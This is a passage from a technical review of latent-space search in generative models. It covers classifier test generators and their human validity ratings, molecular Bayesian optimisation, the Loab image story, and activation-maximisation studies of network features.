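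The study calls an image valid if a person can confidently give it any label from the task, such as a digit, and label-preserving if that label is the original one. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of images that are valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that preserve their label. Images on which the two raters disagreed do not count.

| Test generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
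|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, more strongly | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DeepJanus | Outlines of digits | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |
| Sinvad | Latent codes | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |

A generated image can be valid without revealing a real classifier error. Raters recognised a digit in 90% of Sinvad's house-number images, but only 9% of those digits were still fives. About 8% of the apparent errors were therefore real, compared with 58% for Sinvad's handwritten digits. In most of the other house-number images, the generator had drawn a different digit.

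People also find the house numbers hard to read, because many of the photographs are small and blurred and some include neighbouring digits. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet raters saw the original digit in only 50% of its valid images. The study had no ratings of the untouched photographs, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement existed before the changes. Even so, the gap between 50% and 9% is large.

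Sinvad adds a random value from a standard Gaussian to one coordinate of the code at a time. Two raters agreed on only ten of its 20 pizza images, and they judged six of those ten valid. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad drives the generator's internal values outside the range they had in training. Feature Perturbations keeps the values within that range, and all of its pizza images still showed pizzas, although 20 images is a small sample.

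They also tested two automatic validators. Each uses a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier and rejects images that the VAE reconstructs poorly. Neither checks whether an image still matches its original label. Together, the validators agreed with the human raters 78% of the time. However, both accepted every ImageNet picture, including four from Sinvad that the raters had rejected as showing no real object. The VAE had learned from so many kinds of photograph that it could reconstruct almost any image, even an incoherent patchwork of textures and edges. On handwritten digits, the validators often rejected readable images because of faint background noise.

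### A diffusion test generator that leaves its prior

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) extended such testing to diffusion models. It compared 15 test generators built from VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, with 364 people as judges. The resulting tool is called GIFTbench. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, a team that includes two of GIFTbench's creators, later found a flaw in how the diffusion version moves its codes. They describe the procedure in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026).

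1. Start with a population of codes drawn from the Gaussian prior.
2. Recombine parts of different codes and add Gaussian noise with variance δ to every coordinate.
3. Clip each coordinate to the range that the first codes covered.
4. Decode the codes and keep those that bring the classifier closest to an error.
5. Double δ if the best result has not improved, or reset it if it has. Repeat from step 2.

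Unlike the random movement defined in 2020, this procedure never divides by √(1 + δ), so the added variances pile up. After k rounds, and ignoring the clipping, each coordinate has variance

1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

Weissl and colleagues count a code as off-prior if its squared norm exceeds the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution. They report an average of 28 rounds for ImageNet and 9 for driving scenes, by which point more than half of the codes were off-prior. But 28 fits only one of their three ImageNet classifiers. For the other two, dividing the number of classifier queries by the 25 queries per round gives about 11 and 13 rounds.

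Very little added variance is enough. For Stable Diffusion's usual code of 16,384 numbers, the squared norm has mean 16,384 and standard deviation √(2 × 16,384) ≈ 181. The 99th percentile lies about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or at about 16,808 after a small correction for skew, and

16,808 / 16,384 ≈ 1.026

Increasing the variance by 2.6% therefore puts a typical code on the threshold and about half of all codes beyond it, while making a typical code only 1.3% longer. With 100 coordinates, the variance would have to increase by 36% for a typical code to reach the same percentile.

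GIFTbench sets the first δ to a small fraction of the range of the initial codes, 0.0001 in the setting Weissl and colleagues examined. If that range is 8, from −4 to 4, which is about what 16,384 Gaussian numbers cover, δ starts at 0.0008. Without doubling, nine rounds add 0.7% and leave about 5% of codes off-prior, and 28 rounds add 2.2% and leave about 38% off-prior. If the search fails to improve and δ keeps doubling, the total passes 2.6% in the sixth round. The reported majority of off-prior codes after nine rounds therefore depends on some doubling.

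Clipping does not solve the problem. At first it changes only one or two of the 16,384 numbers. After about 12 rounds of doubling, the variance would be near 4, and clipping would set about 750 numbers to exactly −4 or 4. The distribution of the codes would then also have the wrong shape. In simulations by Weissl and colleagues, the Anderson–Darling test rejected normality early in most configurations.

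These calculations show that the codes leave the prior, but not that the resulting images are worse. Weissl and colleagues did not measure image quality at different code lengths, and a code 1.3% too long may well give a normal image. Dividing the code by √(1 + δ) in each round would be an easy way to test how much the extra length matters.

### Why broken pictures count as successes

The search selects codes by the classifier's answer, regardless of whether the picture still shows a pizza. If some codes decode to a smear, the classifier will probably stop answering "pizza", and the search will keep those codes and build on them. Classifiers also tend to fall back towards a constant guess on unfamiliar images, so the search can succeed because the generator failed, without finding a specific weakness in the classifier.

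The results fit this explanation. GIFTbench changed the predictions of all three ImageNet classifiers every time. In 75% to 84% of cases, the new prediction was not among the classifier's top two classes for the starting image. A gradual change towards a similar class would more often have ended at the second-ranked class. On driving scenes, Weissl and colleagues mostly saw the picture degrade overall until the object detector stopped working properly.

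Their own method, HyNeA, leaves the code alone. It generates an image from ordinary noise and attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion network to the original, whose weights stay fixed. The copy's output passes through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the image does not change. HyNeA then adjusts the copy's weights for this one image to reduce the sum of two terms:

(distance in pixels from the first image) + (classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class)

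The first term discourages large changes to the image, and the second pushes the classifier towards an error. HyNeA backpropagates through the classifier and every denoising step. On ImageNet, it needed 17 to 25 classifier queries per image on average, compared with 282 to 700 for GIFTbench.

Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the original object was still present and how realistic the image looked. The third method in the comparison, Mimicry, mixes the StyleGAN code of one image with a code from the classifier's second-ranked class.

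| | HyNeA | GIFTbench | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the classifier's answer changed | 100% | 100% | 82–95% |
| Original class still present, according to raters | 79% | 46% | 29% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Raters unsure about the class | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Number of images rated | 20 | 4 | 20 |

The difference between ratings of 79% and 46% is large, but GIFTbench's figure comes from only four pictures because it supported only two of the ten classes. There were 20 usable sets of answers, and agreement between raters was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mimicry's low score is partly a result of its design, because mixing a hen with a cock can produce a picture of a cock, which a classifier then correctly labels "cock".

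The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of off-prior codes, because the three methods used different image generators and different kinds of search. HyNeA starts from a typical code but changes values inside the network, so the resulting image may not look normal. When Weissl and colleagues raised its learning rate, the images became visibly less realistic.

### Moving codes towards the average

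In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) better isolated the effect of the code's position by keeping the generator and search the same and changing only StyleGAN's truncation factor ψ. Smaller values of ψ move codes closer to the average. They started from truncated codes, mixed in a rival class as Mimicry does, and searched for the smallest amount that changed the classifier's answer. Two people then judged whether each image still showed its original class.

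| Classifier's task | Confirmed without truncation | Confirmed at ψ = 0.6 | Confirmed errors per 100 starting codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2.2 → 4.4 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 5.3 → 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 4.7 → 10.8 |

Only the improvement on digits is clearly larger than chance would explain. A rise from 13 to 17 out of 25 could easily be luck. The last column is more informative because it shows that truncation also raised the number of real errors found from the same number of starting codes, so a search can find a classifier's mistakes without visiting the edges of the latent space.

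Truncation without mixing sometimes caused errors. Merabishvili and colleagues lowered ψ step by step until the classifier's prediction changed. On MNIST, 19 of 25 such images still showed the original digit. In one example, an unreadable digit became readable as its code approached the average, but the classifier began to misclassify it at the same point.

Truncating the codes also makes the images less varied. At ψ = 0.6 on MNIST, the average perceptual difference between confirmed images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Tests with truncated codes therefore cover fewer of the unusual images on which a classifier might also fail. Lowering ψ further did not keep helping, since only 17 of 25 digits passed at 0.5.

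### Dividing the loss between classifier and generator

A simple correction is to multiply the apparent loss of accuracy by the share of changed answers for which people still see the original class. By this measure, the classifier is responsible for about 46 of every 100 apparent errors for GIFTbench on ImageNet, where every answer changed, and the generator is responsible for the rest. The classifier's share is about 79 of every 100 for HyNeA and 8 of every 100 for Sinvad on house numbers.

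The older face results allow only a rough bound. A chosen step reduced accuracy on reconstructed faces from 98.4% to 33.8%, a loss of about 65 points. If artefacts were as common here as among the shortest steps, discarding every image with artefacts would leave a loss of about 32 points. This probably attributes too much of the loss to the generator, since a face can have a visible flaw and still clearly be a man's or a woman's.

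The correction also attributes to the generator any confusion that existed before the code was perturbed. With house numbers, raters often disagreed with the original label even after tiny changes to pixels. The HyNeA survey did not include the starting images, so some of the objects reported missing may already have been absent from them. To measure how much confusion the generator adds, testers would have to show people the images from before and after the perturbation without saying which is which.

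The split also depends on the classifier. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that images that mislead a good classifier are more likely to be invalid than images that mislead a poor one. As real errors become rarer, a search has to go further to find one and is more likely to reach an invalid image first. A percentage measured on an older network may therefore overstate the share of apparent errors that are real for a newer, more accurate one.

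All of these splits concern deliberately chosen movements of the latent code. None of the studies had people label images after random movements that preserve the prior, so they don't provide a human-checked estimate of how much accuracy a classifier loses under ordinary variation in the code.

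## Reports from molecular design and public image generators

Chemists search latent spaces for new molecules because they can change a latent code as gradually as they like, whereas they can only add or remove whole atoms in a molecule. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, credit this method to Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues (2018), who trained a VAE on SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text.

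Software testers can run a classifier on thousands of generated images at little cost, but a chemist may be able to test only a few dozen molecules in a round of laboratory work lasting weeks. The search for molecules therefore relies on predicted scores, and a wrong prediction can waste an expensive test.

### How the search leaves the data

The usual procedure, latent-space Bayesian optimisation, has four steps.

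1. Train a VAE on a large collection of molecules, whose properties need not be known.
2. Measure the desired property for a small number of molecules and fit a surrogate model, which predicts the property from the latent code. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Find the code that best combines a high prediction with high uncertainty.
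4. Decode this code, measure the resulting molecule, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Step 3 tends to move the search away from the data. A Gaussian process is most uncertain far from the codes it was fitted to, and the search favors uncertain codes. If the Gaussian process has also fitted a rising trend, its predictions can keep rising beyond the last measured molecule. Researchers usually confine the search to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Fan, Doumont and colleagues (2026) note in *Search at the Cost of Sampling* that the chosen codes then tend to collect along the box's boundary.

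Most of a box like this is far from any encoded molecule. Průšek and colleagues bounded each of 256 coordinates at its 1st and 99th percentiles. If the coordinates are roughly Gaussian around zero, a random point in the box has a norm of about 10.7 and a corner has a norm of about 18.6, compared with about 8 for the encoded molecules. The random point's norm is nearly four standard deviations too large, although each of its coordinates is within the usual range. A search guided by a linear surrogate would end at a corner.

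The decoder then receives a code unlike those it was trained on. It may produce an invalid molecule, or a valid one that has little to do with the surrogate's prediction. One laboratory test would expose the error. A computer simulation might not, and Fan and colleagues warn that such simulations can give poor outputs spuriously high scores. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) therefore requires a direction in latent space to produce meaningful changes in the decoded molecules, not just a high predicted score.

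The surrogate's uncertainty does not measure how reliable the decoder is. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (2026) distinguishes the data used to train the autoencoder from the much smaller set of molecules with measured properties. If nobody has measured a common type of molecule, the surrogate's prediction for it is uncertain, but the molecule probably decodes well. The search is least reliable where both kinds of data are missing, and step 3 checks for only one of them.

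### Dark areas in molecular latent spaces

*Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) measured how often decoders fail near the codes of real molecules. It defines dark areas as regions that a latent diffusion model can reach during sampling but that decode to invalid molecules. A molecule is valid if it passes a standard software check of its bonds and forms a single connected piece.

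The researchers encoded 2,000 small molecules from the QM9 dataset, which have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. They added Gaussian noise to the codes at several strengths, up to half the codes' standard deviation, and decoded the results. They compared their autoencoder, TopVAE, with two existing ones, UAE and ADiT. The first row of the table pools all noise levels. The other rows come from a separate, stricter test of 10,000 molecules, which also required every atom to have its reference number of bonds.

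| | TopVAE | UAE | ADiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and connected, all noise levels | 90.5% | 44.4% | 32.6% |
| Stable and connected, no noise | 100% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Stable and connected, strongest noise | 66.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Near-perfect reconstruction of real molecules is evidently a poor guide to what the model produces from codes a short distance away. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes, invalid molecules gathered at the sparse periphery. However, noise also pushes codes outwards, and the strongest noise increases their typical distance from the average code by about 12%. The plot therefore cannot separate the effect of being near the edge from that of being heavily perturbed.

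TopVAE differs from the other autoencoders in three main ways.

- Its decoder first decides which atoms are bonded, and only then chooses the types of atoms and bonds and their positions. If the atoms form separate fragments, a component called TopoBridge adds the most likely missing links until they are connected.
- During training, an optimiser called ChemCO corrects the proposed bonds so that they respect chemical rules, such as the maximum number of bonds per atom.
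- The decoder learns from a correction only when it makes the true bonds more likely.

At the strongest noise, the share of stable and connected molecules fell from 66.2% to 1.0% without TopoBridge and to about 2% without ChemCO. Once the decoder was trained, running ChemCO for 100 steps or not at all made almost no difference, so ChemCO is unnecessary after training. TopoBridge stays in use, so part of the improvement comes from a rule built into the decoder.

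The evidence is weaker for drug-sized molecules. At the strongest noise, only 3.3% of TopVAE's outputs were stable and connected. UAE scored 0% both at that noise level and without noise, so the test shows no effect of noise on it. UDM-3D, a diffusion model built on UAE, has a published rate of 87.9% valid and connected molecules, but when the TopVAE researchers retrained it, only 18.2% of its molecules were valid. They caution that their version may not reflect the original's performance.

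A valid output also does not prove that the code describes a particular molecule. When a diffusion model generated codes for TopVAE, more than 90% decoded to valid molecules after only a quarter of the denoising. These codes still contain a lot of noise, so much of their validity must come from rules the decoder has learned. The noise in these experiments was random, and a search for a high predicted score could find failures that random noise rarely produces.

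### COWBOYS and the case against latent surrogates

Moss and colleagues object to two parts of the standard procedure, the first of which is fitting the surrogate to latent codes. A VAE learns to reconstruct molecules without using their properties, so molecules with similar properties need not have similar codes. Its decoder is also random, so one code can give several molecules with different measured values.

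Moss and colleagues also object to boxes, because a box cannot single out a thin shell. In one VAE with 128 coordinates, 95% of a sample of encoded training molecules lay within a shell only 0.06 thick. They cite the theorem about Gaussian norms, but a shell containing 95% of Gaussian draws would be about 2.8 thick, so the extreme thinness must be a property of that encoder. The molecules that Průšek and colleagues encoded form a much thicker shell.

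Their alternative, COWBOYS, fits the Gaussian process to the molecules themselves. It describes each molecule by a fingerprint m, a list of counts of chemical features, and measures the similarity of two molecules as

K(m, m′) = σ² · (m · m′) / (‖m‖² + ‖m′‖² − m · m′)

where σ² is an adjustable scale. The latent space serves only to generate candidates. Let h(z) be the most likely molecule for code z, f the unknown property and f* the best value measured so far. COWBOYS samples codes with probability proportional to

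P(f(h(z)) > f*) × p(z)

The first factor is the surrogate's estimate of the chance of an improvement, and the second is the prior. The method explores by taking random steps that preserve the prior's variance, as Buzhinsky and colleagues did when testing classifiers, so the proposed codes stay near the Gaussian shell.

The paper's printed rule for accepting a proposal appears to mistakenly count the prior twice, because it multiplies by p(z) when the random steps already account for the prior. Ignoring the surrogate's influence, a long run under this rule would settle at a norm of about √(d/2), which is 11 instead of 16 for d = 256. The runs took only 100 steps, however, and the software may differ from the printed rule.

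With 300 optimisation steps per task, COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19 of 25 molecular tasks, though many of its leads were smaller than the variation between its five runs. In another comparison, standard methods did not match COWBOYS even with 40 times as many steps.

In an additional experiment, Moss and colleagues kept the sampling method but went back to fitting the surrogate to latent codes. The average score fell on 20 of 25 tasks, and on about half of the tasks it was within 0.01 of the score of TuRBO, which searches boxes in latent space. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the surrogate, and less from staying near the shell.

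The method needs a good measure of similarity between structures, and it cannot yet handle tens of thousands of evaluations. It also has to decode every code it considers, up to about 5,000 per round. *Generative Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Scalable Batch Evaluations* (2025) separates generation from selection more completely. Any generator can first produce a large pool of valid molecules, and a second stage then selects from that pool.

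### What each remedy limits

Other researchers keep the surrogate in latent space and restrict the search instead.

| Remedy | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Each coordinate separately | The norm, which is usually wrong |
| Fixed norm | The length of the code | Its direction |
| Normalising flow | Nothing by itself, but it reshapes the space so that training codes look Gaussian | How far the search moves |
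| Mixtures of known codes | The code to normalised combinations of a few examples | The proportions of the mixture |
| Separate surrogate | Predictions to those based on the decoded structure | Which codes to try, unless the prior limits them |

**Fixed norm.** Fan and colleagues search only the sphere of radius √d. Their surrogate is linear, so without this limit its prediction would increase without bound in one direction. On the sphere, the best code for a weight vector b is √d · b/‖b‖. This makes their method at least 100 times faster than the leading alternatives, with equal or better scores on molecules and images. When they decoded the same direction at different lengths with Stable Diffusion, short codes gave pictures that lacked detail and long codes gave overexposed pictures, much like the saturated images from other generators.

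The right radius is not obvious. Průšek and colleagues use the average norm of the encoded molecules, which is half the prior's √d. Fan and colleagues argue that their choice excludes few molecules, because many codes decode to the same molecule and some of those codes lie on the sphere.

In a controlled comparison, Průšek and colleagues found that the benefit of a fixed norm depends on how step 3 is done. They allowed 30 evaluations per run and repeated each of 11 tasks with 40 sets of starting molecules. When the search chose the best of 2,048 random candidates, the sphere beat the box on 9 of the 11 tasks. When the search instead followed the gradient of the surrogate's score, the sphere had no advantage. This may be because gradient ascent can move away from a poor starting point, while the random search can only choose among the candidates it drew.

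A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns one distribution into another. *Latent Heuristic Search* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) used one to turn the latent codes of computer programs into roughly Gaussian vectors. The method searched these vectors for one that a surrogate model scored higher, converted it back into a latent code, and used that code to prompt a language model to write a new program. Because the study used programs, its results may not carry over to molecules.

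On the travelling salesman problem, in which a program must find a short route through many cities, 74% of the new programs ran successfully with the flow and 61% without it. Taking the midpoint between two good programs raised the success rate to 86% but gave longer routes (6.79, compared with 6.61 with the flow and 6.65 without it). The difference between 6.61 and 6.65 is too small to show that the flow improved the routes.

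Ahmed and colleagues' update rule places no limit on the norm, so it does not ensure that the search stays within the training data, although they say the Gaussian prior keeps it there. They acknowledge elsewhere that large steps can lead to codes that decode badly, and that the surrogate can predict improvements that do not occur when the program runs. The method also needed a starting collection of about 4,500 programs.

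**Mixtures of known codes.** Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, begin with K codes that the generator handles well, called seeds. Every new code is a weighted sum

z = w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K, with w₁² + … + w_K² = 1

If the seeds are independent Gaussian draws, the condition on the weights keeps the variance of each coordinate at 1. The search has only K − 1 dimensions, even if the code has thousands of numbers.

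In a test on images, a standard evolutionary search over the full latent space produced only black pictures. Mixtures did no better than ordinary sampling without the condition on the weights, and much better with it. The researchers also designed proteins of 600 amino acids, scoring each design by how much it differed from its predicted structure, so lower scores were better. After 200 evaluations, the median run of ordinary sampling had a best score of 2.33 and no successful designs, compared with 1.19 and seven successful designs when searching mixtures of 24 random seeds.

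Choosing the 24 best seeds from 100 samples improved this to 1.08 and 12 successes, but Willis and colleagues did not count those 100 samples towards the budget. The method also cannot reach anything outside the span of its seeds, and adding seeds to widen that span makes the search harder.

### Loab and negative prompt weights

The best-known story about the edge of a latent space is an artist's report with no controls. In September 2022, Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, published images of a woman with reddened cheeks and dark eyes. Swanson named her Loab and reported finding her that April with a text-to-image generator.

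*‘Haunted’ AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) retraces Swanson's steps. Swanson first entered "Brando::-1", a prompt with a negative weight, to get the opposite of Marlon Brando. The result was a logo with a skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then gave a description of the logo a negative weight, thinking this might lead back to Brando, but got the woman instead. Combining her picture with other images produced more pictures of her, many of them gory.

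Many diffusion models apply prompt weights through a formula called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε₀). The model then uses

ε = ε₀ + w(ε_c − ε₀)

where w is the weight. Suppose that for one number in the image, the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A weight of 1 gives 0.5, and a weight of 7 exaggerates the difference and gives 2.3. A weight of −1 gives −0.1, which is as far from 0.2 as the prompt's own prediction but on the other side.

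A negative weight therefore steers the image away from the prompt, relative to what the model would draw with no prompt, but it does not search for the most distant image. The starting noise can be an ordinary draw from the prior, so the latent code need not be unusual. There is also no reason to expect two reversals to lead back to Brando, because the second prompt was only a short description of the logo.

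It is unknown whether Swanson's generator used this formula. Some systems could instead apply the weight to the vector that represents the text, which might give the model an input unlike any in training. In Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, Swanson declined to name the model but said that Loab exists in several models.

Loab's website says she "likely lives in the outer reaches of the latent space". Nobody has published a measurement of where her code lies. Pfefferkorn and Sunde cite a description of CLIP's latent space as a globe, whose surface has no outer edge.

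Matthew Skala's geometric explanation, relayed by the journalist Max Read, is that many points in a space can share the same farthest point, so many negative prompts could lead to the same image. This is true of a square, where the farthest point is always a corner, but not of a sphere, where every point has its own opposite. The reported facts also give little evidence that many negative prompts lead to the same image, since the first one produced a logo and only the second produced Loab.

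Her persistence in later images is weak evidence too. Swanson used pictures of her as prompts, so Read points out that some of her features should survive, and that many of the images do not look much like her anyway. The gore is harder to explain, but no one reported combining other portraits with the same images to see whether the results were also gruesome.

A proper test would use a named model and many negative prompts with recorded random seeds, and people who do not know the prompts would count how often the same face appears. It would also put other faces through the same combinations. Without such a test, the case shows that one or more generators produced these images, but not that the images came from the edge of a latent space or that the model had a stable concept of this woman.

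### Artists who leave the training data on purpose

Artists have produced many other strange images, often with better-documented methods. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (Broad, Berns and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to make a generative model depart from its training data.

In one project, researchers started from random noise and passed it repeatedly through an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits until the image stopped changing. They grouped the resulting images and discarded the groups that matched real digits. The remaining images were symbols that the model could represent stably but that did not appear in its training data. Because the search was systematic, it shows more of the model's range than a single striking picture could.

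Other artists change the model itself. For the series *Being Foiled*, Broad retrained a face generator to produce images that its discriminator would classify as fake. The faces became increasingly uncanny until the outputs lost their variety, and Broad selected a version from just before that point. In network bending, an artist leaves the weights unchanged but inserts image filters between the layers. Such pictures partly reflect the artist's changes, so they are poor evidence of what the original model learned. They are still useful examples to investigate, especially when the artist has published the model and procedure.

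## What optimised outputs show about a model's representations

Researchers also optimise images to strongly excite one unit of a network, hoping to see what the unit has learned to detect. Some take the resulting images as pictures of features that the network uses on ordinary photographs. Others take them as evidence that the network ignores differences people would notice. Sceptics regard them as products of the optimisation process that reveal little about how the network handles natural images.

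### Searching in pixels and in codes

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the plain form of activation maximisation as gradient ascent on the pixels. Without constraints, this usually produces noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, and suppresses them by randomly transforming the image after each step.

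*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives three objectives that include a constraint. In the formulas, p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c, G is a generator and λ is the strength of the penalty.

```
pixels:           maximise  log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²
density model:    maximise  log p(c | x) + log p(x)
code space:       maximise  log p(c | G(z)) − λ‖z‖²
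```

The penalty in the first objective pushes pixel values towards zero, so the images are mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour. The second objective adds a model of how probable each image is. By Bayes' rule, if both models were accurate, the result would be the most probable image of the class. The third objective is used to search a generator's codes and penalises long ones, which can pull the search closer to the origin than the Gaussian shell where ordinary codes lie.

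Montavon and colleagues compared the three kinds of constraint on a small digit classifier. The classifier labelled every resulting image with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. The classifier's confidence therefore cannot show which constraint is best.

A stronger constraint makes the picture more natural but less informative about the network. When the density model dominates, the search mostly finds images that are probable under that model, which can hide the classifier's faults. When the constraint is too weak, the search finds peaks in the classifier's output that are far from any real data. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend a slightly weak constraint for finding faults and a stronger one for picturing a class that the network recognises correctly.

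### How much of the picture comes from the constraint

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the search in code space in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activity in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. They searched for the code (the layer's activity) whose generated image most activated a chosen unit. They limited each number in the code to three standard deviations, and the resulting images looked almost real.

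They suggested that such images can show which context a unit responds to. If an image optimised for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. But the generator was also trained on photographs in which mowers often stand on grass, so it could have added the grass. They argued that the images' overall structure does not come from the generator. However, image quality was best when they studied the network that the generator had been trained to invert, and it declined for GoogLeNet and ResNet. They also found no correlation between a unit's activity and how recognisable its image was, and they chose their settings by image quality.

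Other methods constrain the image without a generator. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and optimises only the waves' positions. The paper says this keeps the image within the natural image distribution, but later tests suggest that it does not.

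Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran those tests in *VITAL*. They optimised images for ImageNet classes and measured how often the network under study, a ResNet-50, assigned the intended label to these images. They then repeated the test with CLIP, which they had not used to optimise the images.

| Method | ResNet-50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on waves | 21.3% | 6.7% |
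| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not tested | 69.1% |

The ResNet-50 itself usually misclassified the MACO images, even though the search had explicitly raised the score of the intended class. VITAL adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of real photographs of the class, rather than maximising activity. In a study with 58 people, its images were easier to interpret than those from the other methods.

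Part of this success comes from the reference photographs, which already show the class, so a recognisable result does not prove that the network relies on everything visible in it. To reduce this problem for internal units, VITAL gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit. Görgün and colleagues avoid generators because it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network under study.

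### A method for diffusion models

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) extended activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Single channels in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

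1. Find up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the strongest in images from the training set.
2. Generate a starting image while adding the feature's direction to the layer's activity, which is called steering.
3. Encode this image as a latent grid and change the grid by gradient ascent for 100 steps, so that the feature's activity rises at the chosen denoising step.
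4. Decode the grid into a picture.

The search can fail by producing high-frequency noise that activates the feature but means nothing to a person. To prevent this, the method slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the grid before each step and weakens the high frequencies in the gradient. For single channels, it also blurs the gradient and penalises differences between neighbouring values.

The search can also push values in the grid outside the range from −3 to 3, which the decoder rarely received in training. The picture then becomes oversaturated and overexposed. Two penalties address this:

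range penalty = average of max(0, |z_i| − 3)²

moment penalty = |mean of z| + |standard deviation of z − 1|

A value of 2 adds nothing to the range penalty, while a value of 5 adds 4 before averaging. Like the one Pasquini and colleagues used, neither penalty depends on where the values are in the grid.

Without a starting image, the search gave noise for every feature and channel in the comparison. Two features provide evidence that the final picture doesn't merely repeat the starting image. One gave coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the other gave human figures. The steered images used as starting points had no consistent diagonals for the first feature and were mostly plain grey-blue for the second, so the search must have added the diagonals and the figures. Its contribution is less clear for some single channels, whose starting images already resembled leaves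 or crowds.

The training images that most activated the diagonal feature shared little except a diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice without the optimised pictures. By contrast, optimising for a single channel produced a mixture of eyes, paws, fur and feathers.

Both kinds of picture drove activity far above normal. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, against a usual maximum of 3 to 4, and the animal channel reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call the channel's result an adversarial maximum, but excessive activity cannot be the reason, because the readable picture caused it too. They judged all results by eye and tuned their settings on the first 30 features and 30 channels of one layer.

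### Features that predict the class but mean nothing to people

An image can look like noise and still contain evidence that is useful for classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

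A feature f is robust if the average of y · f(x) stays positive even after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose a faint texture makes y · f(x) equal to 0.2 on average, and an invisible change to the pixels can lower it by 0.5. The texture is useful because it helps to classify untouched images, but it is not robust because the attacker can bring the average down to −0.3.

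To find out whether networks use such features, the researchers made a training set that looks mislabelled.

1. Take a photograph from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the changed photograph "cat" and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

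When they chose the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the untouched photographs correctly; guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the small changes must have contained evidence that also occurs in real photographs of the new class. A replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gave 62.0% and 33.4%.

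These features also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks designed for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

They conclude that constraining optimised images to look natural can remove features that the network uses. As long as a network relies on such features, they argue, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

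Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because a generally useful feature should also be enough for learning good representations.

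### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

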